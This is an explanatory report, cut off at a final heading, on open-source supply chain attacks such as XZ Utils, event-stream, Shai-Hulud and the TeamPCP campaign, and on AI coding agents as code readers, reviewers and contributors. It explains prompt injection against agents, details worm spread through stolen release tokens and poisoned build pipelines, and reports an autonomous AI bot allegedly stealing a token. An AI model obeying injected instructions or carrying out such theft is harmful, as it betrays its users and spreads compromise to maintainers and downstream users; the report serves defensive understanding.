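# Open-source supply chain attacks when AI agents read, review and write code

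## What is an open-source supply chain attack, and where do AI agents come in?

In an open-source supply chain attack, the attacker inserts malicious code into a publicly shared project that the victims already trust. Everyone who downloads the project then gets the malicious code along with the software they wanted. This works because almost all programmers build on open-source software, which anyone may read, reuse and propose changes to, instead of writing everything from scratch. A single popular project can be part of thousands of products whose owners have never heard of it.

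Developers share open-source code in packages, which are reusable bundles published under a name and version number for others to install. Registries are public services that store packages and deliver them on request, such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. A package that a program needs is called a dependency. The program's authors choose its direct dependencies, while indirect dependencies are installed because other packages need them. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that the average JavaScript project has more than 1,100 third-party dependencies, up from roughly 670, while a PHP or Python project has about 60. No ordinary team reads 1,100 packages before using them, or checks every new version of each.

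### The path of one small change

An imaginary JavaScript library called datewren converts dates between calendars. A programmer named Ana notices that it mishandles leap years and writes a three-line fix. She can't add the fix to the project herself, so she opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a maintainer can discuss, merge (accept) or close. Maintainers have the authority to merge changes and publish releases. Datewren's only maintainer is Tomas, who looks after it in the evenings. Many important codebases are likewise the work of one or two people, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026).

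Tomas has to trust that Ana's three lines do what her description claims and nothing else. He does not know who she is, and anyone with an account can open a pull request. Reading the code catches honest mistakes fairly well but deliberate sabotage less well. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises a meeting of 18 practitioners from 17 companies. Participants observed that a reviewer can only infer intent from what a change does, and that an innocent bug may do the same harm as a planted one. One participant thought a contributor's whole record was more informative than any single change.

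Once Tomas merges the fix, everyone who uses datewren depends on his judgement, how tired he was that evening, and the security of his account. At a similar meeting, reported in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), officials from six US government agencies said that a buyer of proprietary software must trust the vendor, while a user of open-source software trusts the source code and the process that delivered it.

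Much of that process runs unattended. Datewren's build pipeline, also called CI/CD, is a set of automated jobs that test the code, assemble the package and publish it, in this case as version 2.4.1. To publish, the pipeline needs a release token, a long secret string that works like a password to the registry. Anyone who holds the token can publish as datewren, even someone Tomas has never met. Users trust that the finished package matches the source code they can see, but the scripts that assemble it tend to get less scrutiny than the code itself. One participant at the industry meeting said "build scripts is where everyone has blind spots."

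The registry's software confirms that the token is valid for the name "datewren" and publishes version 2.4.1. This does not guarantee what the package contains, so users at this step are mostly trusting the name. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the intake at 700 to 800 new projects a day, and the registry relies on outside security researchers to scan uploads and report malware.

The last stop is the computer of Priya, who is building a hotel booking site. She didn't choose datewren herself, but her calendar widget depends on it, so npm fetches it with the rest of the dependency tree when she runs the install command. Unless someone has fixed the exact version, she may get 2.4.1 within minutes of its release. When attackers published corrupted releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for connecting programs to AI models, some 40 to 50 percent of installs had no fixed version, according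 to Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*.

Priya's computer may also run an install script, which is code in a package that runs automatically when the package is installed. For years npm ran these scripts for every direct and indirect dependency, with the permissions of whoever typed the command. *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) points out that very few packages need them. Since version 12 in July 2026, npm runs a dependency's install scripts only if the user explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Two rival tools, pnpm and Bun, had already made the same change. This helps, but a corrupted package can still do its damage later, when the finished program runs the code inside it.

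### Where attackers break in

In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) classified attacks at every stage from code contribution to package distribution, and checked the classification with 17 experts and 134 software developers. A follow-up, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), lists 117 attack routes and 33 safeguards. Grouping attacks by the step that the attacker corrupts is less detailed, but it is enough to follow most discussions of the subject.

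| Step corrupted | What the attacker does | What still looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Offers a harmful change, sometimes after a run of useful ones | A pull request from a willing volunteer |
| Maintainer's account | Steals a password or release token and publishes as the maintainer | A new version from the usual publisher |
| Build | Tampers with the scripts or automated jobs that assemble the package | The main source code |
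| Registry name | Publishes a package that people or programs will mistake for another | A successful install |
| Installing machine | Has code run as soon as the package arrives | An everyday install command |

Two common attacks exploit package names. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a near-misspelling of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the name. In dependency confusion, the attacker gives a public package the same name as one that a company uses privately, so the company's tools may fetch the public one by mistake. Neither attack requires access to the genuine project.

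Real attacks often fit several rows of the table. In the XZ Utils case of 2024, the attacker spent years as a helpful contributor, became a maintainer and then corrupted the build. The March 2026 attack on axios, a JavaScript package for making web requests, relied on both the package's trusted name and machines that would run an install script. The bad release listed a second package as a dependency, and that package's install script put remote-control malware on the victim's computer. PyPI describes attackers who collect tokens from developers' machines and use them to corrupt more packages, which then bring in more tokens.

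These categories are best read as places where trust can fail, and a defence at one may do nothing for the others. For example, even if Tomas reviewed every pull request perfectly, an attacker could still steal his token.

### Three jobs for a coding agent

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps with limited supervision. Agents now appear at three points on datewren's path, in the roles of Priya, Tomas and Ana.

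An agent reads and installs code for Priya. When she asks for a booking calendar, the agent picks a widget, reads its documentation, runs the install command and uses whatever arrives. It usually does this with her permissions, on a machine that may hold her passwords and tokens. The agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers, including instructions, code comments and error messages. It is therefore more exposed than an ordinary install command, which never acts on what the documentation says.

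An agent can review code in Tomas's place. It reads a pull request, comments on it and perhaps recommends merging. A tireless reviewer would greatly help a maintainer with one free evening a week, if it is hard to fool.

An AI agent can take Ana's place as the contributor. It may write the leap-year fix at her request, or open the pull request with hardly any human involvement, and Tomas cannot always tell which has happened. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) describes many agents as "silent", meaning that they change code under the developer's own identity and leave no distinguishing mark.

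An attacker might deceive an agent that reads or reviews code, either immediately or through months of patient work. An attacker might also use an agent that contributes code to deceive others. But a reviewing agent might catch malicious changes that people miss, which is the main reason for hope.

The best-known way to deceive an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads so that it will act for someone other than its user. This can work because a language model receives the user's request, the file the agent has just opened and a stranger's comment inside that file as one sequence of words, with nothing that strictly separates commands from content. Developers label the parts and train models to obey the user and treat the rest as information. This training helps, but it sometimes fails, so it doesn't provide the strict separation that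 security requires.

### How much code agents write and review

Estimates of how much AI agents contribute to code depend heavily on who counted and what they counted. The largest figures come from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the annual activity report of the biggest code-hosting site. According to EconoTimes' summary of the findings, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 percent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. That was 110 million agent-drafted pull requests in one month. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports GitHub's caveats that the figure measures pull requests rather than lines of code and includes only agents the company could detect, so the true share is probably higher.

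GitHub's activity totals generally include private company code as well as public projects, and counts of public code alone are lower. AI World looked at a million repositories (project folders) that the Open Source Security Foundation considers critical, and found that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2 percent in October 2025 to 10 percent in May 2026. This may be the most relevant number for supply chain attacks, because so much other software depends on these projects. But it is half a year old, and GitHub's own figure more than doubled in that time. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub in late November 2026 and found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8 percent of them.

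*Agentic Much?* (2026) found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 GitHub projects as of 21 February 2026.

All of these are undercounts, and Khosravani and Mockus give some idea of how large the error can be. They combined several signals in data running to October 2025 and found 850,157 commits (saved changes) by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The usual method, which looks only for the agent's own account, would have found 28,154, about one in thirty. A count based on pull requests alone also missed 79 percent of the projects with identifiable Claude Code commits.

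The evidence on AI code review is more limited. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that by March 2026 Copilot, GitHub's own AI reviewer, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site. GitHub is reporting on its own product, and the figure excludes all competing AI reviewers.

How often a person also reviews the code is harder to establish. Amplifying examined 268 agent-written pull requests merged between 30 July and 28 August 2026, all in projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks). A human other than the author had reviewed 44 percent of them. The sample is small, and some of the unreviewed changes surely had an attentive human author. Still, the result casts some doubt on the common reassurance that agents only write drafts for people to check. Checking has also become more work, as Rojas reports that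 about 87 percent of agent-started pull requests touch more than one file, compared with 79 percent of the others.

### How many malicious packages there are

Counts of malicious open-source packages vary widely. Sonatype, which sells supply chain security, found 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. ReversingLabs, a competitor, found a little over 10,000 that year, 90 percent of them on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Sonatype's total is some forty times ReversingLabs's. Both companies have a commercial interest in the threat, so that interest cannot explain the gap.

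Mass publication probably explains part of it. An attacker with a simple program can upload thousands of nearly identical packages, which a vendor may count as thousands of threats, count as one campaign, or exclude as spam. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* lists large-scale publication among the quarter's main patterns, with npm far ahead of other registries. Mass uploads can raise a registry's removal total much more than they raise the danger to its users. PyPI removed about 500 projects in 2020, about 27,000 in 2021, most of them for dependency confusion, and about 12,000 in 2022, according to its *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023).

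Those PyPI figures count removals, while the more recent ones mostly count detections or reports. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape*, covering January to May 2026, gives a median of 1,000 new threat reports a week and a database of more than 166,000 threats. For PyPI alone, Larson counted over 2,800 malware reports in roughly the year to the 2026 PyCon US conference. Several people may report the same package, so report counts can overstate the number of packages.

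Meanwhile, more new projects are arriving on PyPI. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook cites 130,000 for 2025, or around 360 a day, and by June 2026 Larson put the rate above 900 a day. One full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, handles the malware reports with a few volunteers and outside reporters. They received more than 2,000 reports in 2025 and closed 66 percent within four hours and 92 percent within a day. Even at that speed, a corrupted release of a popular package can spread widely. LiteLLM's were downloaded 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them.

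## How did attackers win a maintainer's trust before AI agents?

An attacker can persuade a maintainer like Tomas to share his authority. This is slower than using a stolen release token, which doesn't require anyone's trust. The best-documented example is the attack on XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most Linux systems.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils since 2009 as an unpaid hobby, and that only about ten people were active in its chat channel. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 packages that depend on XZ, directly or indirectly, in Debian and Ubuntu, two Linux distributions (complete operating systems assembled from many open-source projects).

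### The XZ Utils campaign

In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small fixes. Two years and five months later, an engineer discovered that releases published by Jia Tan contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let its owner run commands on other people's computers without logging in. The dates below are from Cox (2024), *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

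| Phase | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Useful patches | 29 October 2021 to late April 2022 | 6 months |
| Pressure on Collin | Late April to late June 2022 | 2 months |
| Growing authority | July 2022 to mid-March 2023 | 8 to 9 months |
| Control of releases | Mid-March 2023 to 22 February 2024 | 11 months |
| Backdoor | 23 February to 28 March 2024 | 5 weeks |

Jia Tan's GitHub account was nine months old when the first patch to XZ arrived. Jia Tan eventually submitted more than 500 patches to several projects, according to *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky. The first XZ patch only added a settings file for text editors, and the second fixed an apparent build problem. Cox sees nothing wrong with these early patches even in retrospect.

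Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code reasonably well, even when the changes were complicated. When Przymus and Durieux classified every line the account had changed, they found more documentation and translation than program code. This kind of work needs little knowledge of the project and attracts little scrutiny, but it keeps a contributor visible and saves the maintainer work. Some of it probably took little effort. Jia Tan used a grammar checker to find things to correct, and the researchers suspect machine translation because the account covered so many languages. Nealon (2025) points out in *Beneath the Mask* that most of these contributions remain in the source code today.

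The pressure began in late April 2022, when an account named Jigar Kumar complained on the project's mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. In May an account named Dennis Ens politely asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Kumar was harsher by June, writing that Collin had lost interest and that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that "this is an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then used it as a reason for Collin to hand over part of the work.

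Kumar and Ens were probably sock puppets, false accounts posing as independent people. The journalist Brian Krebs noted that many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else online, even in leaked data. Securelist found similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the messages of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. Neither clue proves that one party ran all three accounts, and Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts they examined.

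It is also hard to say how much the pressure achieved, although Cox concludes that it worked. On 19 May, before the harshest messages, Collin had already told the list that Jia Tan was helping him privately and might take on a bigger role. Honest work had made Jia Tan the obvious candidate, and the complaints may mainly have made Collin act sooner. On 29 June he wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

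Jia Tan gained a maintainer's formal powers over the next nine months. From the end of November 2022, bug reports went to Jia Tan as well as the original maintainer. In December, Jia Tan merged a change that no one else had reviewed, the first of 24 such merges that Nealon counted. On 18 March 2023, Jia Tan built and published a release alone.

For most of the following year, Jia Tan behaved like a conscientious maintainer, answering users' questions and announcing releases. Some of this work also gave the account more control over the project. Jia Tan arranged to receive the reports from an automated bug-finding service, and in January 2024 moved the project's website to a host that Collin no longer controlled alone. In June 2023, a newcomer called Hans Jansen contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the contribution was genuine.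 Cox is more suspicious, because Jansen reappeared nine months later to promote the corrupted release and has no other presence on the internet.

### A release that did not match its source

Jia Tan added the hidden code on 23 February 2024 and published it in version 5.6.0 the next day, though Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious commit to 22 January. Most of the malicious material was in the public repository, among sample files for testing the compression software, which reviewers expect to be unreadable. The part that activated it was only in the release archive, the bundle that distributions download and build.

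Collin confirms on the project's website that the trigger was never in the repository, and that Jia Tan created and signed both bad releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Even someone who read all the code in the public repository would therefore have missed a necessary piece of the attack. A difference between the source and the release would not have looked unusual, because release archives routinely contain extra files that build tools generate. One response is reproducible builds, which let outsiders check a release against its source.

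The backdoor targeted SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. SSH doesn't need XZ, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it in a way that also loaded XZ's code. Arch Linux and Gentoo had not made that modification, so the attack did not work there.

On 29 February a developer who knew nothing of the backdoor proposed a tidying-up change that would have cut this indirect route between the two programs, and the relevant project merged it on 5 March. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this made the attacker hurry. Meanwhile, testers on Red Hat's distributions had begun to see errors caused by the backdoor. Jia Tan offered an innocent explanation and on 9 March published version 5.6.1, which stopped the errors.

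The attacker still needed distributions to adopt the new version. Jia Tan wrote privately to a Fedora developer. On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to take 5.6.1, and two more unknown accounts soon supported the request. A Debian contributor objected to the procedure and asked whether the package's regular maintainer was well. One of the new accounts replied that Debian should skip the policy debate and fix the problem. Debian updated to 5.6.1 on 27 March.

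### How it came to light, and how far it had spread

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running a test version of Debian when he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power. In one example from his report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen odd errors from a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ, then traced the problem to XZ itself. He stresses that he is not a security researcher. He alerted the distributions privately on 28 March and the public a day later.

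By then the backdoor had been in Debian's "unstable" version for a month and in its "testing" version for over three weeks. Fedora had shipped it in its development version and in the beta of Fedora 40. These are mostly versions that people run to try out new software, and Freund judged that few distributions had yet adopted the bad releases. *XZ Utils Backdoor*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, says the discovery came only weeks before the code would have entered Debian and Red Hat's main products. Przymus and Durieux know of no case where anyone used the backdoor.

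To clean up the project, Collin went through almost three years of commits and found eight malicious ones. GitHub had suspended his account along with Jia Tan's, and he did not get it back until 2 April. He published clean releases on 29 May. The project has since gained a second maintainer and is now more active than it was before Jia Tan arrived. In August 2025 the security company Binarly found that the backdoor was still in at least 35 ready-made system images on Docker Hub, a public download site. Some were old Debian development builds, which Debian chose to keep as a historical record.

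### Who was Jia Tan?

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Fortune (2024) called the campaign probably state-sponsored, which fits its length and the value of the target. But that attribution is an inference from style and resources, and no published evidence connects the accounts to a government.

It isn't clear how many people were involved. Securelist offers three theories: a small team ran the whole campaign, one person was behind all the identities, or Jia Tan was an honest contributor whom others recruited or manipulated in early 2024. If the third theory is right, Kumar and Ens might simply have been rude users, and no amount of checking in 2022 could have exposed Jia Tan, who was still an honest contributor then.

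The evidence that more than one person used the Jia Tan account is weak. Several of the malicious changes arrived outside Jia Tan's usual working hours, which might mean a second person or just a rush. Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, note that harmless changes had sometimes arrived at odd hours too. They also sorted Jia Tan's GitHub messages by features such as sentence length, punctuation and tone, found that two groups fitted best, and suggest that two people may have shared the account. But one person can easily write differently when welcoming contributors and when dealing with a tiresome bug.

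Time zones have been just as hard to interpret. In *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (2024), Colomar corrected his earlier reading of the timestamps on some recent commits, which seemed to place Jia Tan two hours ahead of Greenwich. He realised that Jia Tan had probably been reworking Collin's commits and had kept Collin's timestamps.

### Event-stream: a handover by email

The attack on event-stream in 2018 needed much less effort. Event-stream, a JavaScript package for handling streams of data, had about two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, was maintaining it for free, no longer enjoyed it and had no use for it himself, according to iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer*. A stranger calling himself right9ctrl emailed to ask if he could take over. eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*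 reports that Tarr told other developers he had simply said yes.

In early September 2018 the new maintainer published a version that depended on a second package, flatmap-stream, which contained malicious code. *The event-stream vulnerability*, from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects, reports that the files on GitHub looked innocent but the copy on npm contained extra code, a mismatch much like the later one in XZ. At the time nothing required the two to match.

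The code stole from users of Copay, a bitcoin wallet. npm, the company that ran the registry, explained that the code had no effect outside one company's development setup, so most developers who installed it suffered no harm. That narrow aim also helped to hide it. According to Snyk, a security company, the bad dependency went unnoticed for two and a half months, until a user named Ayrton Sparling reported it on 20 November. Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) puts the number of downloads by then at 8 million. As with XZ, the discovery began with an unrelated nuisance, in this case a puzzling warning from another developer tool.

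Many people blamed Tarr. In *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), he answered that he had written the code for fun while learning and had long since moved on, and that many other packages were probably now a burden to their authors. His reply is fair, because a maintainer who wants to stop can abandon the package, leaving its bugs unfixed, or give it to whoever volunteers, and neither choice is obviously safe. Tarr was also not being paid to check a volunteer's background.

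### The University of Minnesota's test on Linux

The third case was an experiment by Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, researchers at the University of Minnesota, to test whether a stranger could get security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They used the term "hypocrite commits" for changes that seem to fix a small problem but introduce a more serious one.

In August 2020 they emailed a few such patches to kernel maintainers under false names. They planned to wait for a maintainer's approval, then reveal the flaw and supply a correct patch before the bad one entered the code. They reported that the method was practical, and blamed the kernel's complexity, the volume of patches and a process that lets anyone contribute. A major security conference accepted their paper for 2021.

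Kernel developers objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent and wasted volunteers' time. In April 2021, more patches of doubtful value arrived from the same university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, then stopped accepting the university's contributions. Kernel developers rechecked more than 400 earlier ones and found that most were fine. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper.

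The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board also disputed the result. It said maintainers had rejected or ignored every test patch that was actually flawed. The experiment can't give a success rate for this kind of attack, because it used so few patches and there is no agreement on how many succeeded. It is still a useful contrast with XZ and event-stream, because the false contributors had no reputation to rely on and didn't ask for maintainer powers. Each patch had to pass review on its own merits, in a project with many experienced reviewers.

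### Similar approaches to other projects

On 15 April 2024, two weeks after the discovery of the XZ backdoor, two foundations that support open-source software warned that the attack might not be an isolated case. Their alert, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024), describes a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The senders used different names but overlapping email addresses. They asked for an urgent update to one popular project to fix unspecified critical vulnerabilities, and they asked to become its maintainers despite having contributed little to it.

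The foundation gave the senders no access. Its staff recognised a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects hosted elsewhere, and alerted those projects' leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency. The alert does not name the projects or the senders, and it does not establish any connection with Jia Tan. The foundations considered the attempt credible, but pushy amateurs might send much the same emails, and nobody has shown publicly what the senders would have done with access.

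Their list of warning signs includes unknown people who vouch for one another, files that reviewers can't read, and urgency that pushes a maintainer to skip a check. They also advise maintainers to notice how a conversation makes them feel, since self-doubt and the feeling that they aren't doing enough may be signs of manipulation. Collin's critics in 2022 seemed to be trying to provoke those feelings. The OpenJS senders, by contrast, wrote to a council with written security policies and had done no useful work to make their request plausible.

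### What a trust-building campaign needs

Taken together, these cases suggest five ingredients. The attacker has to supply the first three, while the project usually supplies the other two.

1. Patience. The XZ campaign lasted 29 months, and the malicious phase took up only the last five weeks. All that time was at risk, since one unrelated change to another project could have made it worthless.
2. Useful work. Jia Tan made hundreds of honest contributions and took over real chores. Much of this was documentation and translation, so the attacker did not need to be an expert for all of it.
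3. Several identities. Two accounts pressed Collin to share control, and three pushed Debian to adopt the result. Each needed an email address, a believable voice and some reason to care. Most had hardly any history, and nobody checked at the time.
4. An exhausted maintainer. Collin was unwell and Tarr had lost interest. Both were unpaid, and both had good reasons to welcome help.
5. Review that trusts reputation. After a year of good work, Jia Tan could merge changes that no one else had read, and distributions accepted a release because the usual person had signed it.

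An attacker does not always need all five. One email was enough to take over event-stream, because Tarr was ready to give the package away. The OpenJS senders apparently had several identities, but without useful work they failed. Useful work seems to be the hardest ingredient to defend against, because a project can't refuse it without harming itself. Most maintainers hope for a newcomer who fixes bugs, answers questions and offers to take on more. Przymus and Durieux had the whole record and knew about the attack, but still found Jia Tan's behaviour hard to tell apart from an enthusiast's. Other researchers are trying to detect false personas statistically.

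Large organisations can more easily stop relying on reputation. Lin and colleagues report that some companies at the 2025 industry meeting now treat every commit as potentially malicious, whoever wrote it. A project with one maintainer has no second person to check commits, which participants at the meeting thought was why Jia Tan had won Collin's trust so easily.

These common features come from a small and probably skewed sample. Slow SSH logins exposed the XZ backdoor, and a stray warning message exposed event-stream. A more careful attacker might have avoided both mistakes, and one who had so far made only legitimate contributions would look like an ordinary volunteer.

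## How do stolen credentials spread an attack across thousands of packages?

An attacker with Tomas's stolen release token could publish a malicious release immediately, whereas Jia Tan worked on XZ for more than two years before publishing one.

One stolen token can also lead to others. Suppose the attacker releases a version of datewren that searches every computer it reaches for passwords and tokens. Most people who install it, like Priya, only use packages, but a few also publish their own and keep their publishing tokens on the same computer. The attacker uses those tokens to publish corrupted versions of their packages, and the people who install them have their passwords and tokens stolen in turn. The attack grows as long as each corrupted package leads, on average, to more than one other.

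Build pipelines are even better places to look for tokens than developers' laptops, because they hold release credentials and may install fresh dependencies many times a day with nobody watching.

PyPI distinguishes these attacks from most of the malware it receives, which arrives in new packages that attackers still have to get someone to install. An attacker can run the cycle by hand and choose which stolen tokens to use. Malware that spreads from one victim's packages to the next on its own is called a worm.

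### Shai-Hulud

The best-known worm of this kind, Shai-Hulud, appeared on npm in September 2025. According to VentureBeat (2026), the attackers began by phishing a single maintainer, tricking them into giving up a login. From that account the worm spread to more than 500 packages, collecting npm tokens, GitHub secrets and keys to cloud services. The US government's cybersecurity agency issued an advisory, and GitHub, which owns npm, overhauled how publishers prove their identity.

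A second version of the worm, known as "The Second Coming", appeared in late November. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, identifies the malware in a major outbreak of August 2026 as a descendant of the worm.

*Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) links Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP, a cybercrime group that became known in late 2025. But the code of the worm's third version appeared online in May 2026, and anyone could then use it. TeamPCP offered a $1,000 prize for the largest supply chain attack carried out with the worm, measured by the weekly and monthly downloads of the corrupted packages. The group also said it would buy any useful access that contestants gained. Shai-Hulud's code in a package is therefore no longer good evidence that TeamPCP put it there.

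### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

TeamPCP's best-documented campaign began with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many build pipelines run it automatically. In late February 2026, someone exploited a badly configured automated job in Trivy's repository and stole a token. Aqua then replaced its credentials but missed some, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). On 19 March, TeamPCP pushed a malicious Trivy release through every distribution channel at once, which put malware inside thousands of build pipelines. Otto names the European Commission and GitHub among the victims.

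Sources disagree about who carried out the February theft. Otto says it was TeamPCP, while Integrity360 (2026) attributes it to an autonomous AI bot called "hackerbot-claw". Both could be right if TeamPCP ran the bot or got the token from whoever did, but that is speculation.

A security scanner is an unusually good place to hide this kind of malware because careful teams run it on everything they build, often in the same pipeline that holds their release tokens.

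Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that a worm called CanisterWorm then spread on npm, and that the attackers next reached tools made by Checkmarx, another security company. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* dates the Checkmarx attack to 23 March. Compromised releases of LiteLLM followed on 24 March, and of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone and messaging services, on 27 March.

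In a statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), LiteLLM's maintainers say they believe the attack reached them through Trivy, which their pipeline used for security scanning. Integrity360 adds that the pipeline had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so it picked up the compromised release, which stole the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI.

Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the LiteLLM attack, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). A bug in the malware helped him find it by making the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed. Trend Micro argues that the theft might have continued unnoticed if the code had been better. Similar mistakes exposed the XZ and event-stream attacks.

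PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes after that. Thirteen users reported it in all. For Telnyx, reports from people PyPI already trusted triggered an automatic quarantine, but the whole process took 3 hours 42 minutes.

PyPI counted 119,000 downloads of the two bad LiteLLM versions, while InfoQ gives just over 40,000 and refers to only one version. PyPI's figure is the better one because PyPI runs the registry and counted both versions. Both figures can overstate the number of victims, since one company's pipeline may download the same package hundreds of times. The security company CloudSEK, whose analysis Krebs cites, found that the attack had collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

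### TanStack and the May wave

On 29 April 2026 an attacker corrupted four npm packages from SAP, the German business software company. SAP said in a statement quoted by Snyk (2026) that the attacker hijacked the release workflow, which could publish packages without anyone's approval. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Socket, a campaign called "Mini Shai-Hulud" began that day, and that Socket suspects TeamPCP is behind it.

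*Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) also lists the password manager Bitwarden's command-line tool among the group's targets before mid-May. The tool would have been an attractive target because people use it to handle their passwords.

The next large victim was TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building websites. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attacker opened a pull request on the morning of 11 May and closed it within the hour. No maintainer merged it, but one of TanStack's automated jobs had already run the attacker's code, which left contaminated files in a store that the release pipeline also used. That evening a maintainer merged two legitimate, unrelated changes. Each merge started the release pipeline, which loaded the contaminated files, and the malware inside them obtained permission to publish.

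Within six minutes, the malware had published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages without the attacker stealing an npm token. The pipeline used trusted publishing, which replaces long-lived tokens with temporary credentials, and the malware took one of these credentials while the pipeline was running.

The malicious commit carried the forged author name "claude". TanStack points out that the author was not Anthropic's real model. Coding agents now make many genuine commits, so the name might not have attracted attention.

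TanStack's summary says an outside researcher detected the attack within 20 minutes, but the timeline in the same document puts the first report at about 19:50 UTC, half an hour after the first bad versions and 24 minutes after the last. The document also credits two different people with the discovery. Either way, an outsider noticed first, because TanStack had no alarm on its own releases. The attack was also fairly easy to notice, since the malicious code made the project's tests fail. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have gone undetected for hours longer.

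The first report listed 14 affected packages. About an hour later, TanStack had scanned all 295 of its packages and found that 42 were affected. It could not delete most of the bad versions because npm does not let publishers remove a package that other packages depend on. The maintainers had to mark the versions as unsafe and ask npm's security staff to take them down.

Larger totals for the same attack include packages from other publishers. According to NewMaxx, security companies had found at least 169 affected packages and 373 bad versions on npm and PyPI by 12 May. Sixty-five of those packages belonged to UiPath, an automation company, and others belonged to the AI company Mistral.

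Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies harmed. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the intruders reached the company's GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. The company hired Mandiant, an incident response firm, for an independent audit.

GitHub was also a victim that month. According to Krebs, one of its developers installed a code extension containing TeamPCP's malware. The group claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 repositories.

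### The arrests

On 26 August 2026, police in Perth arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. At a press conference the next day, the Australian Federal Police (2026) estimated that the group's code had potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations. They also estimated that the group had stolen over half a million credentials and at least 300 gigabytes of data, and that victims had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on cleaning up. The charges against the two men are allegations.

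The police figure for the whole campaign is smaller than CloudSEK's figure of 2,500 organisations for LiteLLM alone. This may partly be because the two figures measure different things, since malware can collect an organisation's keys without anyone using them to break in. The police also gave a minimum, and expected to find evidence of more victims on the devices they had seized.

The arrests may not stop the attacks. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told Krebs that TeamPCP was more "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" than a gang with one operator. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told Otto that the conditions behind the group had not changed and that there would be another.

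### The fake company that fooled axios's maintainer

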